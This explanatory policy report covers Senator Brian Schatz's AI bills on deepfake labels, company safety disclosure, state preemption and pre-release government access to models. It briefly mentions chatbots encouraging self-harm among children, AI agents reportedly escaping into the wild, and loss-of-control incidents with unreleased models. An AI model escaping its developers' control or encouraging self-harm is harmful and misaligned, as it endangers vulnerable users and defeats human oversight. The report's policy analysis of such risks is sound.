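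Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That ruling is a poor guide to Schatz's bill. It was based on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and Congress, unlike a state, can override that law. Mendez also did not decide the First Amendment question, and his ruling applied to only two platforms, as Legal Newsline reported.

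California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, in September 2025. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, the legal group representing Kohls, the challengers also asked the court to find AB 2655 unconstitutional. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported the challengers that March. A First Amendment ruling from the Ninth Circuit would matter much more than one from a trial judge.

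Courts would probably uphold the machine-readable disclosure and the chatbot notice. A disclosure hidden in a file leaves the picture looking as its maker intended. Courts would probably also uphold the visible label for advertisements, but could well block it for satire and political art. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to defend that label with evidence like Höltervennhoff's, which shows a gain of about three percentage points and some harm to true posts. Exempting obvious parody and limiting the label's size would make the bill easier to defend in court.

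### Is the United States behind?

Warner is right that other jurisdictions have moved first. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also approved labeling rules or were about to apply them by March 2026, according to Indicator. The three best-known sets of rules are these:

| Jurisdiction | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and metadata on AI-made text, images, audio and video | September 2025 |
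| European Union | Labels on publicly available AI-made media, especially deepfakes | Scheduled for August 2026 |
| California | Hidden disclosures, an optional visible label and a free detection tool from large providers | Scheduled for August 2026 |

By December 2026, China's rules have been in force for more than a year, and the scheduled start dates in the EU and California have passed. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give AI systems already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual revenue.

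Sen. Mark Warner's office said he also wanted the bill's "disclosure and anti-circumvention model" to become the global standard. In some respects the United States would be catching up with China, which already penalizes people who remove labels or falsely label human work as AI-made. China's rules also cover text, which the 2026 bill leaves out.

Indicator published its disappointing detector test on August 12, ten days after California's law was scheduled to take effect. The result suggests that a legal duty does not quickly produce reliable tools, though some of the thirteen companies may have been too small for the law to cover. California's approach is easier to defend under the First Amendment than Schatz's because providers must offer users a visible label but need not force one on them.

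## What other AI rules has he backed?

Schatz has also backed rules for AI companies themselves. He has pressed developers to publish more about the safety of their models, tried to stop the Trump administration from penalizing states that regulate AI, and joined a bill to give the federal government access to new models before release. He leads fewer efforts on deepfakes, where he has one bill about unwanted sexual images. None of these proposals has become law.

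### How company disclosure differs from labels

A label shows viewers that AI made a particular picture or recording. Company disclosure rules require a developer to publish facts about its models, such as which dangers it tested for, what it found and what safeguards it added.

A company could do well on labeling and badly on safety reporting, or the reverse. For example, it could label every image correctly but publish nothing about whether its chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves.

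Access before release is different again, because it informs only the government.

| Rule | What it reveals | Who finds out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content label | That AI made this item | Anyone who sees or hears it | When they come across it |
| Company disclosure | A model's risks and safeguards | The public | Usually at release and afterward |
| Pre-release access | How the model behaves in the government's own tests | The federal government | Before the public can use it |

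### The letter to eight companies

On December 16, 2025, Schatz and three other senators asked eight companies to commit to timely, consistent disclosures when they release models. The other signers were Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma and Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2025) lists the recipients as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka. The last two are best known for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support.

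The senators were responding to reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children. They asked for long-term research into how chatbots affect people's emotional and psychological well-being. They also wanted companies to keep monitoring their models after launch, when use by millions of people can reveal problems that a launch-day report could not cover, and to publish new findings about security and user safety.

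The senators argued that if companies struggle with relatively well-understood risks, people should doubt their ability to manage more complex ones. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company might guard carefully against helping someone build a weapon while failing to protect lonely teenagers. But both kinds of safety depend on looking for problems and acting on them, so failure at one is some evidence of failure at the other.

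The senators also compared model cards and system cards to nutrition labels. Developers use these cards to describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. The comparison fits the cards the senators want better than the ones that exist now. Food companies have to list the same nutrients in the same format, so shoppers can compare products quickly. AI developers largely choose their own tests and formats, and some cards run to hundreds of pages.

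Few parents will read a system card. Schatz has made the same complaint about privacy notices, but it matters less here because outside researchers can read the card for everyone else. The senators said that disclosure helps these third-party evaluators assess a model's risks.

### The AI Systems Transparency Act

The letter had no legal force. Nine months later, on September 24, 2026, the same four senators announced the AI Systems Transparency Act, which would make disclosure compulsory. The FTC would enforce the requirements for "certain AI companies," according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Companies would have to publish information about user data, safeguards and risks, according to *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026). Britt's office presented the bill as a safety and transparency measure in a release carried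 by Targeted News Service.

The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, but it has little to check when a company publishes nothing about a risk. If companies had to publish this information, the FTC and anyone else could compare what they said with what they did.

A similar House bill, backed by Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, would direct the FTC to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. One supporter, Chris MacKenzie of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said transparency would encourage companies to compete on safety and privacy. SAG-AFTRA, which supported Schatz's 2023 labeling bill, also endorsed Beyer's.

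That competition works only if people can compare the companies' answers. If each company picks its own tests, the company that tests least may look safest because it has the fewest failures to report. A disclosure law could prevent this by specifying some of the tests or by making companies list the ones they skipped.

Disclosure also does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it has described honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups raised this problem in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. They argued that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards, and they called for mandatory independent audits. Common Cause and Public Citizen, which both endorsed Schatz's 2026 labeling bill, signed the letter.

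### State laws and the GUARDRAILS Act

In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order meant to keep states from regulating AI. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order pressures states instead, including by threatening to withhold federal funds.

Schatz responded to the order in 2026 with the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards (GUARDRAILS) Act, which would prevent it from taking effect. Democratic senators Coons, Chris Murphy, Tammy Duckworth, Lisa Blunt Rochester and Andy Kim joined him. Beyer and four other House Democrats introduced a companion bill, according to *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, from Schatz's office.

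Schatz said that getting AI right is up to Congress, but that Washington should not punish states "for acting in the public interest in the meantime." The phrase "in the meantime" leaves room for a good federal law to replace state ones. It also fits his 2024 remark about a patchwork of laws pushing companies toward a federal one. That pressure would disappear if Washington blocked the states first.

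The opposing argument is that AI products cross state lines. If one state required a visible label and another a hidden one, a developer would have to build both, which would be harder for a start-up than for Google. California also has so much of the technology industry that its legislature can, in effect, set rules for people who cannot vote there. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* treated California's lead as an important problem for the federal government, but noted that New York's AI safety legislation overlaps with California's transparency rules. This overlap weakens the cost argument, since a company can reuse much of its work.

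The strength of the case depends on what the national rule would be. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described a House draft that would override state regulation for three years and place advanced models under federal governance. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the development of standards. The time limit would force Congress to revisit the question, but states would lose binding rules immediately, before the federal standards were ready.

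The House draft is milder than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Public Citizen called the removal a major victory over the AI industry. The Senate is less united against overriding state laws than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted with the majority and then vowed to revive the moratorium.

The groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would protect the strongest state laws, but it would not give companies a single rule.

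The GUARDRAILS Act has little chance while Trump is president. He would have to sign a repeal of his own order, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

### Federal access before release

In June 2023, a month before his first labeling bill, Schatz planned to introduce the Senate version of the National AI Commission Act. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half the members, to write three reports over two years, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Bipartisan bill proposes blue ribbon panel* (2023).

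By September 2026 he wanted much more than a study. On the day the disclosure bill was announced, he joined Mark Warner and Andy Kim in introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner's office said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the bill would set enforceable safety and security standards. Grube reported that it would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share any new model with the federal government before releasing it to the public.

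A separate bill that Warner introduced in July shows how such access could work. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described it as mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. The fine for not complying would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or at least $3 million for 30 days, which a leading developer could easily afford.

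Companies can disclose only what they looked for. With access to a model, government testers could run their own tests, including classified ones, to see whether it can help someone break into a power grid. But if the government collected model weights, its copies would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and the review would delay useful products along with dangerous ones.

Access also does not stop a release unless somebody has the power to block it. Senate negotiators were discussing such a power in mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws, which is a difficult trade for someone with Schatz's views.

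### Cruz's objection

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a committee vote and a long debate but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and the Senate soon left Washington until after the midterm elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

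Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and was working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By the morning of Warner's request, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he wanted to move forward but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

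These talks help explain the objection, because Warner's request would have bypassed Cruz's committee and sidelined his bill. Cruz's wish to override state laws was probably another reason. Federal safety rules are the main thing he can offer Democrats in return, and he would lose that leverage if the rules passed on their own.

There is a good procedural case against passing the bill this way, because it was five days old and a hearing could have examined the questions about security and delay. But Cruz controlled the committee's schedule, and his own talks had not produced a bill. Schatz and his colleagues had little reason to expect success, but the attempt put an opponent on record five weeks before an election.

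### The Civil Beat interview

Just after the attempt, Schatz told Grube, a reporter for the Hawaii news site Civil Beat, that AI was perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and needed regulation to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He said AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were already escaping into the wild and causing real harm. He added that the companies building them should not regulate them.

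The headline quoted Schatz's aim as "humans in control," and he wanted safety rules in place before something "horrifying" happened. He made the same argument for labels in 2023, that Congress should act before the harm occurs, but about a much smaller danger. He did not claim to know that such a disaster was coming.

A small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, but that doesn't show these are the right ones. Testing before release would help most with dangers that testers can find in a few weeks. It might not help with an agent that escapes while its developer is still building or testing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained in their September letter that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A rule that applies only shortly before public release could miss those incidents.

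In 2024 Schatz complained that colleagues weigh down small bills by adding protections against catastrophic risk. He has avoided this so far by keeping labels, company disclosure and model access in separate bills.

### His record on deepfakes

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated August 3, lists Schatz as the lead Senate sponsor of one deepfake bill, the CONSENT Act. Other senators are the lead sponsors of the better-known deepfake bills.

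| Bill | Lead Senate sponsor | What it does or would do | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Ted Cruz | Makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Richard Durbin | Lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
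| NO FAKES Act | Chris Coons | Gives people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | Introduced |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Amy Klobuchar | Bans materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates that is meant to influence an election or raise money | Introduced |
| CONSENT Act | Brian Schatz | Lets people sue over intimate images they receive without consent, including AI-made ones | Introduced |

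The tracker names only lead sponsors, so Schatz may have cosponsored some of the others.

Schatz's CONSENT Act would protect the person who receives an image. If a man sent a coworker an unwanted AI-made nude picture of a singer, the coworker could sue him under the bill, but the singer would need a law like the DEFIANCE Act. The CONSENT Act is therefore a poor answer to the question Schatz faced in 2024 about fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift, because Swift was the main victim.

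The NO FAKES Act would give Tom Hanks something that a label cannot, which is a way to have the fake advertisements taken down.

### After the 2026 election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and AI became an issue in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate majority. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to quickly set guardrails for AI in the next Congress.

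A letter published by Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) shows that Colorado's John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a first-day plan. He wanted more outside evaluation of models and a possible select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Such a ban would restrict how companies develop AI, whereas Schatz's bills mostly require them to reveal or share things.

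In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Giella (2026) reports that Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. As majority whip, Schatz will count and gather votes for whatever the party brings to the floor.

Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship when Democrats take over in January 2027, but he could still block any request for unanimous consent. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely maximum at 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes.

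Four Republicans have joined Schatz on his labeling and company disclosure bills: John Kennedy, John Curtis, Britt and Lankford. If Democrats held 56 seats and stayed united, those four could give such a bill 60 votes, though the president would still have to sign it. The GUARDRAILS Act and the Risk Management and Security Act were introduced with only Democratic sponsors, so finding votes for them would be harder.
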